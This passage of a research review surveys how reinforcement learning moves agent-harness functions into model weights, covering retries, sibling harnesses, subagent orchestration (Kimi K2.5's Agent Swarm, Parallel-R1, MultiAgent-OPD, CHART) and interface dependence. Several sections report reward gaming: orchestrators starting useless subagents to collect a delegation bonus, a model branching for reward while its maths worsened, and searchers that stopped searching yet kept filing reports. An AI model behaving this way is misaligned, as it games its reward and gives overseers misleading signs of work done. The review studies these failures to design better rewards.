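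Joint training still improved the model. Both versions started from a model that succeeded on about 26% of single attempts, and the jointly trained one gained eight points while the other gained 12. The smaller gain seems more likely to come from using part of the training on checking and revising, which left less for writing programs from scratch, than from a reward that encouraged careless first drafts. Each step was rewarded only for its own result, so a first program that failed earned nothing even if a later revision passed. The version that scored 38% also wrote slightly longer answers, about 65,500 tokens compared with 60,000, and longer answers went with higher accuracy throughout the study.

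The separate stages also provide an example of absorption. Training the model only to judge whether a given program was correct raised its single-attempt success at writing programs from about 20% to 26%. When the researchers then trained it to write programs, it reached about 38%, compared with 33% for a model that had skipped the checking stage. Learning to do the harness's checking seems to have helped the model avoid errors in its first attempts.

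Training also lengthened the model's reasoning. As the average answer grew from about 20,000 to 60,000 tokens, accuracy rose with the logarithm of the length. Some of the extra text may be attempts that the model abandons within one answer. If so, the weights have absorbed less of the harness's work than it appears, because some retries have moved from the harness into the model's output, where they still take time and computing power.

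### Learning from other harnesses

Retries are only one part of a harness. In *Harness-S*, Zhang, Jiao and colleagues (2026) tried to train a model with help from many harnesses and then remove that help. They started with one basic harness and had a language model edit it repeatedly, with each edit aimed at a particular kind of failure. This produced a pool of "sibling" harnesses with different prompts, tools and rules. Most fixed some failures and caused others.

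During training, the model first made eight attempts at each task in the basic harness. If any succeeded, GRPO used that group as usual. If all eight failed, GRPO could learn nothing from the group, so a set of language models chose eight sibling harnesses and the model made one new attempt in each. These attempts replaced the failed group. For testing, the trained model used only the basic harness.

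The table gives the average success rate of a 4-billion-parameter model on tasks involving phone-style apps (AppWorld), software repair (SWE-Gym) and databases (DBBench). All the tests used the basic harness.

| Training | AppWorld | SWE-Gym | DBBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 31.9% | 17.5% | 56.9% |
| GRPO | 49.0% | 22.5% | 64.0% |
| GRPO, with eight more attempts after a failed group | 51.9% | 23.3% | 64.7% |
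| GRPO, with sibling harnesses after a failed group | 56.9% | 28.8% | 71.0% |

The third row is a control that adds retries without adding new harnesses. Extra attempts in the same harness helped a little during training, and attempts in different harnesses helped more. Using different harnesses also produced more groups with both successes and failures, 79% on AppWorld compared with 71% for extra attempts in the same harness and 65% for plain GRPO. On AppWorld, mixing different harnesses into every group did slightly worse than plain GRPO, so it mattered that they were used only when the model had failed.

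The model kept some habits from its rescues. In 68% of AppWorld runs, it looked up how a function worked before first using it, compared with 38% after plain GRPO. In one training task, a sibling harness helped it recover a Venmo account by reading a code from an email, resetting the password and checking that the new one worked. Later, in the basic harness, it followed the same procedure for an Amazon account, while the plain GRPO model read the inbox but never changed the password. The frequencies come from a language model's labels and the two account recoveries are selected examples, but both are consistent with the scores.

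Training also reduced the need for the sibling harnesses. Choosing a suitable harness for each AppWorld task raised the average success rate by 13.5 points over the basic harness before training, but by only 4.6 points afterwards. The basic harness was the first choice for 1.5% of tasks before training and 22.5% afterwards. Some of this would probably have happened with plain GRPO too, because a better model has fewer failures for a sibling harness to fix. Testing the plain GRPO model with the same choice of harnesses would show how much of the change came from the rescues.

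### Which improvements move into the weights

A model can learn only some of the ways a harness improves a score. Tian, Hu and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Harness Evolution Hits a Ceiling* using DeepPlanning, a benchmark in which an agent looks up flights, hotels and attractions and writes a travel plan. They divided the failures broadly into process failures, where the agent repeats itself, runs out of steps or gets blocked by its own harness, and content failures, where it delivers a poor plan.

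They first had a language model rewrite the harness over several rounds while the agent's weights stayed fixed. Next, they collected the agent's best runs in the improved harness and trained the same model to imitate them. This training used LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights, and did not involve reinforcement learning. Finally, they tested the original and trained weights in both harnesses on 72 tasks they had not used in either earlier step.

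| Model | Weights | Original harness | Improved harness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | Before training | 0.164 | 0.297 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | After training | 0.290 | 0.379 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | Before training | 0.323 | 0.442 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | After training | 0.454 | 0.449 |

Before training, the improved harness added 0.119 to the 9B model's score. After training, it added nothing, and the model did as well in the original harness as it had in the improved one before training. The 4B model also gained in the original harness, but it still did better in the improved one. Tian and colleagues treat most differences under 0.035 as noise, so the 9B result is clear, but it is unclear whether the harness's benefit to the 4B model really shrank from 0.133 to 0.089.

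A placebo test showed that the content of the training runs mattered. When the researchers shuffled the model's outputs among the training examples, training made the 9B model much worse. But the improved harness might not have been necessary, because the model might have gained nearly as much by imitating its best runs in the original harness. Testing this would require training a model on those runs.

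Training mainly taught the 4B model to finish. It delivered a plan in 78% of runs in the original harness, up from 55%, and repeated itself less, but it produced as many poor plans as before. The 9B model already delivered a plan nearly every time, and training cut its content failures from 28% of runs to 5%. The weaker model improved its execution and the stronger one its planning, which looks a little like learning mechanics before strategy, though finishing a task isn't a matter of speed or numbers, and the difference may simply reflect the runs each model had to imitate.

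From these differences, Tian and colleagues concluded that developers should improve the harness while process failures dominate, and start training the weights when the agent nearly always delivers a plan and most remaining failures are poor plans. This rule needs an exception for weak models. Rewriting the harness produced no measurable gain for three models whose delivered plans scored only 0.13 to 0.17, because fixing a process failure just let the agent deliver another bad plan.

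Some parts of the harness were unnecessary even without training. Removing the 9B model's compulsory checkpoint, its exit check or the rules that blocked certain actions made no measurable difference. But removing a file of lessons from earlier runs lowered the model's score on the unused tasks by 0.076, and removing its running record of the task, along with the controls that relied on it, lowered the score by 0.145.

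The same method failed to move the harness's benefit into the weights on WebArena-Lite, a set of web-browsing tasks. Rewriting the harness raised the 9B model's score on held-out tasks from 0.256 to 0.344. Most of the improvement during development came from letting the model see the last two web pages in full instead of one. Training on successful runs then produced no measurable gain in either harness, and scores in the original harness were slightly lower than before.

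Tian and colleagues conclude that a model can learn improvements in what it writes, but that improvements in what it sees have to stay in the harness. This makes sense, since training can't supply the contents of a page the model can no longer read. Astra's gain on ARC-AGI-3 from keeping its earlier reasoning also seems to be an improvement in what the model sees. However, the conclusion rests on two benchmarks that differ in many other ways. A model could also learn to compensate for losing a page by writing down the important parts before it disappears.

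### When the model is too small to replace the harness

Even if a model sees everything it needs, it may be unable to do the harness's work by itself. In *Understanding the Benefits of Scaffolds through Computational Separations*, Gai, Block and Risteski (2026) record the work of a model with a harness (the teacher) and train another model without one (the student) to reproduce that work in a single pass.

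The first experiments used tiny models of 0.68 million parameters on two simple tasks. One was to generate Dyck sequences, in which every opening bracket has a matching closing bracket in the right place. The other was Sokoban, a puzzle in which a player pushes a box through a small grid to a target. For both tasks, one harness let the model go back when a checker's score fell. In Sokoban, a second harness used A* search, a standard method that keeps a list of possible positions and explores the most promising first.

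Students of the same size as the teacher's model never matched the teacher. Those trained from scratch did worse than the base model, and those that started from the base model stayed close to its level. More examples, longer training and different mixtures of data did not close the gap. Larger students matched the teacher and eventually outperformed it.

To explain why, Gai and colleagues use a problem about finding a path through a network. The argument runs as follows:

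1. A puzzle can be drawn as a network of points joined by arrows. Each point is a position, and each arrow is a legal move. Solving the puzzle means finding out whether any path leads from the start, s, to the target, t.
2. The teacher's model answers only one simple question, whether an arrow joins two given points. This is a lookup in a table.
3. The harness keeps a list of the points it has reached and asks about the arrows leaving each one. In a network of N points, it needs at most N² questions to learn whether t can be reached.
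4. The student has to answer the whole question from the complete network. A language model passes its input through a fixed number of layers. Under standard assumptions, circuits of fixed depth can do anything such a model can do in one pass. Computer scientists call the problems that these circuits can solve TC⁰.
5. A short written chain of reasoning doesn't help. If its length grows only with the logarithm of the input size, the number of possible chains is small enough for a circuit to check all of them at once. The student therefore remains within TC⁰.
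6. Path-finding is among the hardest problems in a class called NL, which contains the problems that a machine with very little memory can solve if it always guesses correctly. If the student could solve every path-finding problem, TC⁰ would contain all of NL. Most computer scientists believe that it doesn't, though nobody has proved this.

If that belief is correct, no student of this kind can match the harness on every network, however long it trains, because no setting of its weights performs the computation.

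The fifth step has the weakest connection to current practice, because reasoning models write chains of many thousands of tokens and the proof covers only very short ones. In another experiment, Gai and colleagues show how much chain length matters. They trained models to simplify arithmetic expressions that took 20 steps, and varied how many of those steps the models learned to write out. With a harness that picked valid steps from 16 suggestions, accuracy was high however many steps the models wrote. Without it, accuracy was much lower for models that wrote few steps, then rose sharply between 18 and 19 steps to match the accuracy with the harness.

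The theorem also concerns networks of unlimited size, while the Sokoban grid has only 25 squares. Limited computing power is one explanation for the students' failure there, but the backtracking harness also had an outside checker, whose scores the student had to predict for itself. A* search is better evidence for the theory, because it relied on the model's own preferences and a simple measure of distance. A simpler form of backtracking, which deleted a fixed number of symbols after an error, was easier to learn. A student of the same size matched it on familiar Dyck sequences, though not fully on unfamiliar ones.

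A similar gap appeared with an ordinary language model on competition maths. The harness had Qwen3-1.7B write many solutions independently and then combine them in stages into a final answer. The base model scored roughly 31%, the harness reached 43.6% with 85 calls to the model, and the best students of the same size levelled off at about 36%. The students recovered most of the harness's benefit when it made few calls, but they did much worse with the largest arrangements because they had to reproduce a very long record of the work in one answer.

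Replacing the student with a 4-billion-parameter model closed the gap, but the larger model was presumably already better at maths, so its score doesn't show how much of the harness's work it had learned. Gai and colleagues also tried the harness on QED-Nano, a 4-billion-parameter model already trained with reinforcement learning on mathematical proofs. Versions with up to seven model calls gave no clear benefit. A larger version helped, but its full record would have been more than five times as long as their limit for training a student.

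## Training models to use parallel copies

Developers can give a model a tool that starts copies of itself and train it to direct them, instead of teaching it to reproduce its harness's work in a single answer. The copies are a model-invoked advantage. If the argument about game agents holds here, a model rewarded only for success will learn to exploit them. The search agent CHART did learn to send several searches at once when trained with a reward that had no term for parallel search. Directing copies is harder, because the model has to give each copy a sensible subtask and combine what they find.

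### Kimi K2.5's Agent Swarm

The best-documented attempt is Agent Swarm, which Moonshot AI built for its open model Kimi K2.5. Zhang (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces*, calls it the clearest public example of a trained orchestrator, a model that has learned to divide up work and delegate it. OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code also run subagents, but Zhang found no public statement of whether either company trains coordination with reinforcement learning.

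Moonshot's technical report, *Kimi K2.5* (2026), describes training an orchestrator that can use tools itself or start a group of subagents, each with its own subtask and working history. The orchestrator receives the subagents' results but not the full record of how they got them. Reinforcement learning updates only the orchestrator. The subagents run on frozen weights from an earlier stage of the model's training, and the orchestrator treats their reports as outside information, like a web page.

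Moonshot froze the subagents because the final result is weak evidence of how well any one of them performed. An answer can be correct despite a subagent's mistake, or wrong despite good work that the orchestrator misused. Training everything at once was also likely to be unstable. With the subagents frozen, any improvement during this stage must come from the orchestrator getting better at deciding when to start them and what to ask for.

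The reward has three parts:

r = λ₁ × r_parallel + λ₂ × r_finish + r_perf

Here r_perf measures how good the final result is, r_parallel rewards the orchestrator for starting subagents, and r_finish rewards it for the share of subtasks the subagents complete. The weights λ₁ and λ₂ set the size of the two bonuses and shrink to zero over the course of training.

The first bonus is there to prevent serial collapse, in which the orchestrator settles into doing everything alone. Suppose that it solves half of its tasks alone but only 30% when it delegates, because it divides the work badly. A reward for success alone would then favour working alone, and the orchestrator would never get the practice that might raise its success with subagents to 70%. If r_parallel is 1 whenever it delegates and λ₁ is 0.3, delegating badly earns 0.6 on average and working alone earns 0.5, so it keeps practising.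 (These numbers are invented, since the main text doesn't give the weights.)

The same bonus can be exploited. An orchestrator that never improves beyond 30% still earns more by delegating as long as λ₁ stays above 0.2. It may then start many subagents without dividing the task usefully, which Moonshot calls spurious parallelism. The second bonus, r_finish, makes this harder because the subagents have to complete their subtasks. But those subtasks can be trivial, so the stronger protection is probably reducing both bonuses to zero by the end of training, so that useless subagents earn nothing.

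### Counting only the longest branch

Moonshot also changed how it measures the length of a run. It divides a run into stages, and in each stage the orchestrator either uses a tool or starts a group of subagents. The number of critical steps is

critical steps = sum over all stages of (S_main + max S_sub)

where S_main is the number of steps the orchestrator takes in that stage, usually one, and max S_sub is the number taken by the subagent that works longest.

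Suppose a question requires research on four companies, which takes 10, 12, 8 and 30 steps. An agent working alone needs 61 steps, 60 for the research and one to write the answer. An orchestrator can start four subagents in one step, wait for the slowest, and write the answer in another step. That makes 1 + 30 + 1 = 32 critical steps, although the agents take 62 steps in total. If the orchestrator splits the 30-step job into two 15-step jobs, the total stays at 62 but the critical steps fall to 17.

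Limiting critical steps gives the orchestrator a reason to delegate even after the bonuses end. Under a limit of 40, the agent working alone runs out of steps and fails, while the orchestrator with four subagents finishes. But counting critical steps doesn't discourage waste. Adding five subagents that repeat the same research would leave the count at 17, as long as none of them took more than 15 steps.

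Moonshot also wrote training tasks that a single agent would struggle to complete within its limits, such as searching many independent sources, reading long documents and downloading large numbers of files. It designed the tasks so that working in parallel would be the natural solution, without telling the model to do so in the prompts.

Over training, the orchestrator's accuracy and its use of parallel subagents rose together. It may have learned to delegate from its successes, but for part of that time the reward also included a bonus for starting subagents. The report's main text doesn't include a run without the bonus, so it can't establish that serial collapse would have occurred without it, or that rewarding success alone would have taught delegation.

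### What the swarm gained

WideSearch is a benchmark in which an agent fills in large tables with facts from the web. Agent Swarm raised Kimi K2.5's item-level F1, a score that combines the accuracy and completeness of the table entries, from 72.8% to 79.0%. It also reached target scores 3 to 4.5 times faster than a single agent. The speedup was largest at the highest target, an F1 of 70%, because the single agent's time rose steeply with the target while the swarm's rose only a little.

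The gain was larger on BrowseComp, a set of hard research questions, where accuracy rose from 60.6% to 78.4%. Much of that gain may come from managing context rather than from working in parallel. A single agent that discarded its history when it ran out of room scored 74.9%, so the extra workers may account for as little as 3.5 of the 17.8 points. Subagents also save context, since each one keeps its own search results and returns only what the orchestrator needs. *Kimi K2.5* describes the swarm as a form of context management.

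The score rose from 41.6% to 58.3% on Swarm Bench, but Moonshot built that benchmark from tasks that reward dividing the work. Moonshot reported all these figures itself, and Zhang notes that nobody has independently reproduced the training results. Elapsed time and critical steps don't measure total work, so some of the higher scores may come from the swarm doing more searching.

### Learning the behaviour from examples first

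Reinforcement learning can't reward a behaviour that never occurs. Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2025) had this problem in *Parallel-R1* when they tried to teach Qwen3-4B-Base, a small model, to think in parallel about maths problems. They wanted the model to write a marker to start branching, then several separate lines of reasoning and a summary of them, and to continue from the summary, but the base model never did this.

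The researchers therefore began by training the small model to imitate examples, which they prompted a stronger model to produce. The stronger model used the correct format on 83.7% of easy school problems but on none of nearly 18,000 harder ones. The easy examples were enough to teach the small model the format, and after training it branched in 95.6% of its answers.

The next step was reinforcement learning on harder problems. For a version of the model in which the parallel branches can't read one another, Zheng and colleagues compared three rewards:

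| Reward | Answers with parallel branches | Average accuracy on four benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers only | 13.6% | 47.1% |
| Parallel branches | 80.3% | 43.5% |
| Alternating between the two | 63.0% | 46.8% |

Under a reward for correct answers alone, the model had the highest average accuracy of the three, even though it mostly stopped branching, which looks like serial collapse. The examples had taught it to branch on almost every problem, and it may have learned that most problems didn't need it. When the reward favoured branching, the model branched but got worse at maths. It scored 43.5%, below the 45.1% of a model that had trained with ordinary GRPO and never branched.

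A second version, whose branches could read one another, did better. It trained first on easy problems, with a reward that required both a correct answer and at least one set of branches, and then on harder problems, with a reward for correct answers alone. It finished with 48.9% accuracy and branched in 27.3% of its answers. A model that had the same two rounds of reinforcement learning without branching scored 45.3%. But that model had not first imitated the stronger model's solutions, which may explain part of the 3.6-point difference.

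As training progressed, the model's branches also tended to move from early in an answer towards the end. Zheng and colleagues interpret this as a shift from exploration to verification. In their view, a weak model branches to find a solution, while a stronger one finds a solution first and then branches to check it in several ways. They suggest that early branching had become risky because it could introduce errors into a solution the model could already reach directly. Their main evidence is the position of the branches and two examples, one from early in training and one from late, so the change in purpose is less certain than the change in position.

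Branching may also help a model learn even if it later branches less. In another run, the researchers alternated the two rewards for 200 steps and then rewarded only correct answers. The model branched less and less, but its accuracy on the 2025 AIME kept rising, to a peak of 25.6%, which Zheng and colleagues report as a 42.9% relative improvement over their baseline. If this holds up, it is a form of absorption, in which parallel work early in training produces a model that needs less of it later. But the 25.6% is the peak of one run, measured on only 30 problems.

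*DPEPO* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) also begins with imitation, but its agent gets four identical copies of a simulated household or science laboratory for each task. At each step, the agent chooses which copies to act in and sees all the results together. The researchers wrote five example runs by hand, had DeepSeek-V3.2 produce between 500 and 1,000 more for each benchmark, and trained the agent to imitate them before starting reinforcement learning.

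The reward in *DPEPO* discourages the agent from repeating itself, either within one environment or across several. Each rollout first gets a GRPO score for success or failure. Varied steps then get more of the credit for a success and less of the blame for a failure. If every rollout succeeds, all the scores are zero and variety has no effect. This makes the variety bonus harder to game than a reward for each subagent.

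A 7-billion-parameter model trained this way succeeded on 98.2% of household tasks, compared with 77.5% for ordinary GRPO and 91.6% for the best method with full results. But in training, a rollout counts as a success if the agent reaches the goal in any of its four environments. If the tests use the same rule, this agent has up to four chances at each task, while the others have one. Four independent attempts by the GRPO model would succeed 99.7% of the time if every task were equally hard. Real tasks vary, so the true figure would be lower, but until it is measured, it is unclear how much of the agent's gain comes from coordinating its attempts rather than from having four of them.

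### Rewarding only the final answer

A reward for correct answers doesn't always lead to serial collapse. In *From Delegation to Coordination*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained research agents with no bonus for delegating or saving time. One model, Ling-3-Flash, served as both the main agent and its subagents, and each main agent could start up to 16 subagents. The model had supervised training before reinforcement learning and could already delegate when reinforcement learning began.

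The researchers compared three ways of continuing from that point. The first trained only the main agent and kept the subagents fixed. The second trained all the agents and gave each the same credit for the final answer. The third, called LEAD-RL, used a second model to judge every subagent's report. This kept helpful reports from losing credit for the team's failure and misleading ones from gaining credit for its success.

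| Training | BrowseComp accuracy | Critical steps per question | Total steps divided by critical steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised training only | 72.5% | 403 | 1.35 |
| Main agent trained, subagents fixed | 70.4% | 422 | 1.42 |
| All agents trained, shared credit | 71.0% | 323 | 1.39 |
| LEAD-RL | 73.5% | 244 | 1.71 |

The ratio in the last column would be 1 if the agents never worked in parallel. Training only the main agent, with a reward for the final answer, is the closest thing to Moonshot's method without its bonuses. The ratio rose slightly after this training, so the model kept its existing habit of delegating instead of collapsing into working alone. It didn't learn to delegate better, since its accuracy fell by two points.

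LEAD-RL made delegation more efficient without a penalty for extra steps. It used 39.5% fewer critical steps than the supervised model and was one point more accurate, though the accuracy gain could be chance. Wu and colleagues suggest that more reliable reports leave the main agent with less to check, but they didn't measure this. The result is only partial evidence for learning from success alone, because the judge could see the correct answer and decided which subagents deserved credit.

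Supervised and reinforcement learning together barely changed how much the Ling model worked in parallel, but they increased the benefit it got from subagents. The original model had a ratio of 1.69 in the same harness, compared with 1.71 for LEAD-RL. The original model scored 58.0% with subagents and 59.0% without them. After both stages of training, it scored 73.5% with subagents and 66.5% without them.

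Without subagents, the trained model scores 7.0 points lower and the original model 1.0 point higher, a difference of 8.0 by the subtraction used for retries. This isn't a proper measure of resource dependence, which would need a model that had the same amount of training without subagents. But when both models work alone, the trained one still scores 7.5 points higher than the original, so learning to delegate doesn't seem to have reduced its unaided ability.

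### When the searching stops

Sun, Zhao and colleagues (2026) found a much worse outcome in *MultiAgent-OPD*. In their system, a leader divides up a question, searchers look for evidence and write reports, and an answerer gives the final answer. A single 4-billion-parameter model plays all three roles. In the full method, a previously trained teacher model guides the searchers word by word, and the system averages 38.7% across seven question sets.

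To find out whether the teacher was necessary, the researchers removed it and rewarded the searchers only for the team's final answer. They tested this version on 1,000 questions as training went on:

| Training step | Runs with no search | Runs that gave an answer | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1.2% | 64.8% | 27.0% |
| 200 | 0.4% | 78.8% | 30.9% |
| 300 | 0.5% | 49.9% | 26.0% |
| 400 | 100% | 99.3% | 21.8% |
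| 500 | 100% | 99.5% | 19.2% |

Between steps 300 and 400, the system stopped searching and its accuracy fell. It didn't search once in the 20,000 runs of the final tests, yet in 99.5% of them the leader still assigned subtasks and the searchers still wrote reports. The average score was 17.8%, compared with 28.6% for the same system before training. This differs from serial collapse because the leader kept using its subagents, even though they no longer searched.

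A small bonus did not prevent this. The leader received up to a tenth of its reward for steps in which the searchers ran searches, but the searchers received no such bonus. They received the same credit whether or not the answerer used their reports, and none if every rollout for a question had the same result.

Skipping the search may also have been a better strategy in training than in the tests. At step 300, half of the runs never reached an answer, and a run that doesn't search is much more likely to finish. The tests allowed one answer, but in training the answerer could offer five, and the team received full credit if any was right. This best-of-N advantage comes from the harness, and it makes guessing from memory more likely to earn credit. Sun and colleagues don't propose this explanation, and they note that their experiment doesn't isolate the effect of each training choice.

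The same study includes a simpler system, with one searcher and one answerer, that kept searching. The searcher received most of its reward for correct answers and a small bonus for searching at least twice. The system averaged 2.9 searches per question and scored 36.1%. The bonus went directly to the searcher, whose report always reached the answerer, so training could more easily connect a search with its result.

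Subagents can also do real work that doesn't help. In Context-Folding, an agent opens a separate branch for a subtask and keeps only a summary of what the branch found. A version trained to run several branches in parallel read more web pages than one that ran them one at a time, but it did not score higher. A second branch has little to do when each fact is needed to find the next.

### How well current models orchestrate

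Many models can direct subagents to some extent without special training in a particular harness. In Wu and colleagues' harness, subagents raised Qwen3.8-Max's BrowseComp accuracy from 63.2% to 72.3% and DeepSeek V4 Pro's from 67.4% to 75.3%. Neither model was trained with LEAD-RL, though their developers may have trained them to delegate. The original Ling model, which is much smaller, gained nothing.

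*SwarmBench* (Gao, Jin and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models as orchestrators on 400 problems of eight kinds, including downloading sets of files, finding the cause of a computer failure and writing long surveys. The orchestrator had to delegate because it couldn't use tools or answer alone, and the researchers hid part of each task from it. The benchmark therefore measures how well a model directs others, but not whether it would choose to delegate.

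OpenAI's GPT-5.4, which newer models have since overtaken, had the highest average score at 50.5, followed by Claude Sonnet 4.6 at 43.5. Even GPT-5.4 scored only about 10 out of 100 on finding the cause of failures and on a treasure hunt that required two kinds of subagent. Another model graded the orchestrators' work and rated them lower on combining the subagents' results than on dividing the task or assigning the parts.

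Claude Haiku 4.5 averaged 23.8 on the tests as a single agent and 33.1 as an orchestrator directing subagents, but its score on downloading files fell from 40.1 to 34.3. It could choose subagents from several different models, so part of the average gain may come from those models' abilities and not from having more agents.

Kimi K2.5 ran more subagents at once than any other model, but it ranked ninth of the ten, with an average of 32.8. It saved less time than Claude Sonnet 4.6, which ran slightly fewer subagents. Gemini 3 Flash, which ran a moderate number, saved the most time. On the benchmark's wide-search task, which resembles the work Moonshot trained Kimi for, Kimi scored 12.1, while GPT-5.4 scored 38.7.

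One possible reason is interface dependence. Moonshot trained Kimi to direct copies of itself in Moonshot's own harness, while SwarmBench gave it a different harness and mostly small models to direct. Kimi may have kept the habit of starting many subagents but lost some of the skill that made them useful. The results fit this explanation but don't confirm it, because Gao and colleagues didn't test Kimi as it was before the swarm training. Kimi also came second on finding the cause of failures and on the treasure hunt, so it kept some of its skill at delegating.

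### When copies are useful, unused or wasted

These results mostly fit the arithmetic for model-invoked tools, under which rewarding success alone teaches a model to use copies if it already tries them sometimes and does better with them. Models didn't try branching often enough to learn it this way until Zheng and colleagues supplied examples. The original Ling model did no better with subagents than without them, so it didn't meet the second condition.

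A model doesn't use its copies when it does as well or better alone. That may have been the right choice for most of the maths problems in *Parallel-R1*. It is a mistake only if practice would have made the copies worth using. A model may also keep habits from training when they no longer make sense. Moonshot found that models trained under strict length limits often kept cutting their reasoning short when they later had more room. A model trained on tasks it can finish alone might likewise ignore subagents when a larger task needs them.

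Models game the reward when it depends more on using copies than on what the copies achieve. The clearest example is the model in *Parallel-R1* that was rewarded for branching, although its branches were lines of reasoning, not separate agents. Moonshot's shrinking bonuses and the indirect bonus in *DPEPO* are both meant to encourage practice without permanently rewarding useless work. The searchers in *MultiAgent-OPD* suggest that removing such a reward isn't enough, because agents that share credit for the final answer can stop contributing even without a reward for doing so.

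None of these results closely matches the prediction from game agents or the tentative explanation for AlphaStar's weaker play under looser action limits. Most of these language models needed examples, bonuses or step limits before they used copies well. For them, delegation was more like aircraft in StarCraft, which weaken an army until the player knows how to use them, than like an easy gain in speed.

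Moonshot could test this more directly by training its orchestrator without the bonus for starting subagents, once with a limit on critical steps and once with a limit on total steps. If the orchestrator learned to delegate only under the critical-step limit, it would be responding to how the harness counts steps. If it also learned to delegate under the total-step limit, where extra copies don't allow more steps, the benefit would have to come from dividing the task and keeping each agent's history short.

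## Changing the harness after training

Kimi K2.5's low score on SwarmBench may have come from an unfamiliar harness, but that test changed the harness, the subagents and the tasks at once. Other researchers have trained a model under one harness and then changed the harness but not the weights, sometimes altering only one detail. They found strong interface dependence, but much weaker evidence of resource dependence.

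### A search habit tied to its prompt

Zhang and colleagues trained a search agent under a single prompt. Under other prompts that called for parallel search, the agent searched in parallel on 45% of its turns, up from 37% before training. Under prompts that did not call for it, the rate fell from 5% to 2%.

The test prompts came from a pool of 33, written in different styles, languages and formats for the same task. Nineteen include a request for parallel search or mention it as part of some agent format. The other 14 hint at efficiency or give no advice. Another 12 prompts were held out, so no model trained on them. They specify how many searches a turn may contain but leave the strategy open.

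One remedy is to train under more prompts. Zhang and colleagues tried fixed sets of up to 33 prompts and compared them with CHART, their method, which replaces the active prompts during training. Each model trained for 200 steps and answered the same 150 questions.

| Prompts in use at one time | Parallel turns, pool | Parallel turns, held-out | Accuracy, pool | Accuracy, held-out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
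| No training | 24% | 2% | 36.4% | 35.8% |
| 1, fixed | 27% | 0% | 45.6% | 40.6% |
| 3, fixed | 42% | 2% | 50.7% | 49.6% |
| 9, fixed | 57% | 5% | 49.8% | 43.3% |
| 33, fixed | 18% | 0% | 42.5% | 33.8% |
| 1, rotating | 72% | 71% | 46.8% | 39.2% |
| 3, rotating | 85% | 89% | 51.2% | 51.3% |
| 5, rotating | 96% | 99% | 51.2% | 50.6% |
| 9, rotating | 39% | 3% | 48.0% | 41.4% |

The model learned to search in parallel under the held-out prompts when the training prompts were rotated with no more than five active at once, but not when they were a fixed set. With three rotating prompts, it used parallel search on at least 80% of turns under 23 of the 33 pool prompts. The paper's claim that CHART succeeds on all 33 depends on 60 further training steps, which the fixed-set runs did not receive.

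### Why rotation helped

Zhang and colleagues attribute the failures to how GRPO learns from differences between parallel and serial rollouts. As the share of parallel turns, u, rises from 63% to 91% under the single training prompt, the factor u(1 − u) in the earlier formula for tool use falls from 0.23 to 0.08. The model then has little left to learn from that prompt, and it has had no practice with the others.

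A large fixed set has the opposite problem of giving each prompt too few rollouts. Each training step has 512 rollouts, so three prompts get about 170 each, but 33 get only about 16 each. This matters because what the model learns under one prompt mostly doesn't carry over to the others.

CHART is designed to avoid both problems. Every 20 steps, the trainer tests the model on 50 questions under each prompt. An active prompt "graduates" once the model searches in parallel on at least 85% of its turns with that prompt. The trainer then brings in the prompt whose rate is closest to 60%, preferably one between 40% and 80%. At 60%, u(1 − u) is 0.24, close to its maximum of 0.25. As parallel searching spreads to other prompts, those that began near zero presumably rise into this range and become useful for training too.

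The results depended on how the trainer chose replacement prompts and whether it kept replacing them. When it picked new prompts at random, accuracy on the held-out prompts was 30.6%, lower than without any training. The model hardly ever searched in parallel under many of the randomly chosen prompts. When the trainer stopped replacing prompts after 100 steps and kept training on the last three, the model searched in parallel on only 7% of held-out turns, compared with 89% for the full run.

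One result fits this explanation poorly. In another version, the trainer removed a prompt as soon as a running estimate reached the graduation level, instead of waiting for the next test. This should have saved rollouts for prompts the model could still learn from. But only four prompts graduated, compared with 12 in the standard version, and the held-out rate was again 7%. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the extra steps turn the behaviour into a default. They may be right, but parallel and serial rollouts differ least often during those steps, so the fading contrast can't be the full explanation. It also doesn't explain why training on all 33 prompts lowered the parallel rate below the untrained model's.

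### What the lost habit cost

On the held-out prompts, losing the habit of searching in parallel seems to have reduced accuracy only a little. The model trained on one fixed prompt almost never searched in parallel there, but it scored 4.8 points higher than the untrained model. The model trained on three fixed prompts gained 13.8 points, though it searched in parallel on only 2% of turns. The harness allowed five turns, so this model could usually make only about five searches per question. The model trained on three rotating prompts could make up to 25, but it scored only 1.7 points higher than the one trained on three fixed prompts, and with 150 questions that difference could be chance.

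The model trained on three fixed prompts lost nearly all its parallel searches but only 1.1 points of accuracy when it moved from the pool to the held-out prompts. The model trained with one rotating prompt kept its parallel searches but lost 7.6 points of accuracy. Something other than the number of searches must have made the unfamiliar prompts harder for it.

The habit did save time. When Zhang and colleagues compared parallel and serial training, the parallel agent averaged 2.5 turns per question and the serial agent averaged 10.9. A company that rewrites its agent's prompt could therefore lose a mechanical advantage and mainly notice that the agent has become slower.

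Parallel search may matter more for accuracy on other tasks. On a shopping task with new questions and a different search system, models trained on fixed sets scored between 36.1% and 38.1%, about the same as the untrained model's 37.5%. Models trained with rotation, using one, three or five prompts, scored between 42.6% and 43.7%. They also searched in parallel more often, although rotation may have taught them other things that helped.

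All of this is interface dependence. The evidence comes from one model and one behaviour, and Zhang and colleagues changed only the system prompt. They did not rename tools or add distracting ones, although a new harness might do both.

### Changing the order of the fields

Mu and colleagues made a smaller change with a much larger effect. They used reinforcement learning to train Qwen3.5-2B, a two-billion-parameter model, on short web tasks such as ticking the right checkboxes or clicking five numbered tiles in order. At each decision, the harness gave the model a structured record of the instruction, the page's state and the available actions. The trained model completed 85.0% of 576 test tasks.

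The researchers then reversed the order of the fields in that record without changing the fields' contents, the actions or the rewards. Success fell to 19.2%, and the model's preferred action changed in 52% of situations. Showing the actions as a list had almost no effect on success, which was 86.0%. Reassigning the letters that stood for the actions lowered success to between 57.1% and 68.2%.

This is an unusually clear case of interface dependence because Mu and colleagues could compute the best possible policy exactly and confirmed that it was the same under every presentation. The model also had the same time, attempts and available actions. However, it had to choose each action by writing a single letter, without reasoning first. A larger model that can think about the record before acting may be less sensitive to the presentation.

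They also trained a copy of the model under each of six harnesses and tested every copy in all six. In each harness, the copy trained there had preferences closest to the best policy. Training made the copies better at the tasks in general, but part of what each copy learned was specific to its harness.

### Return as a ceiling minus a mismatch

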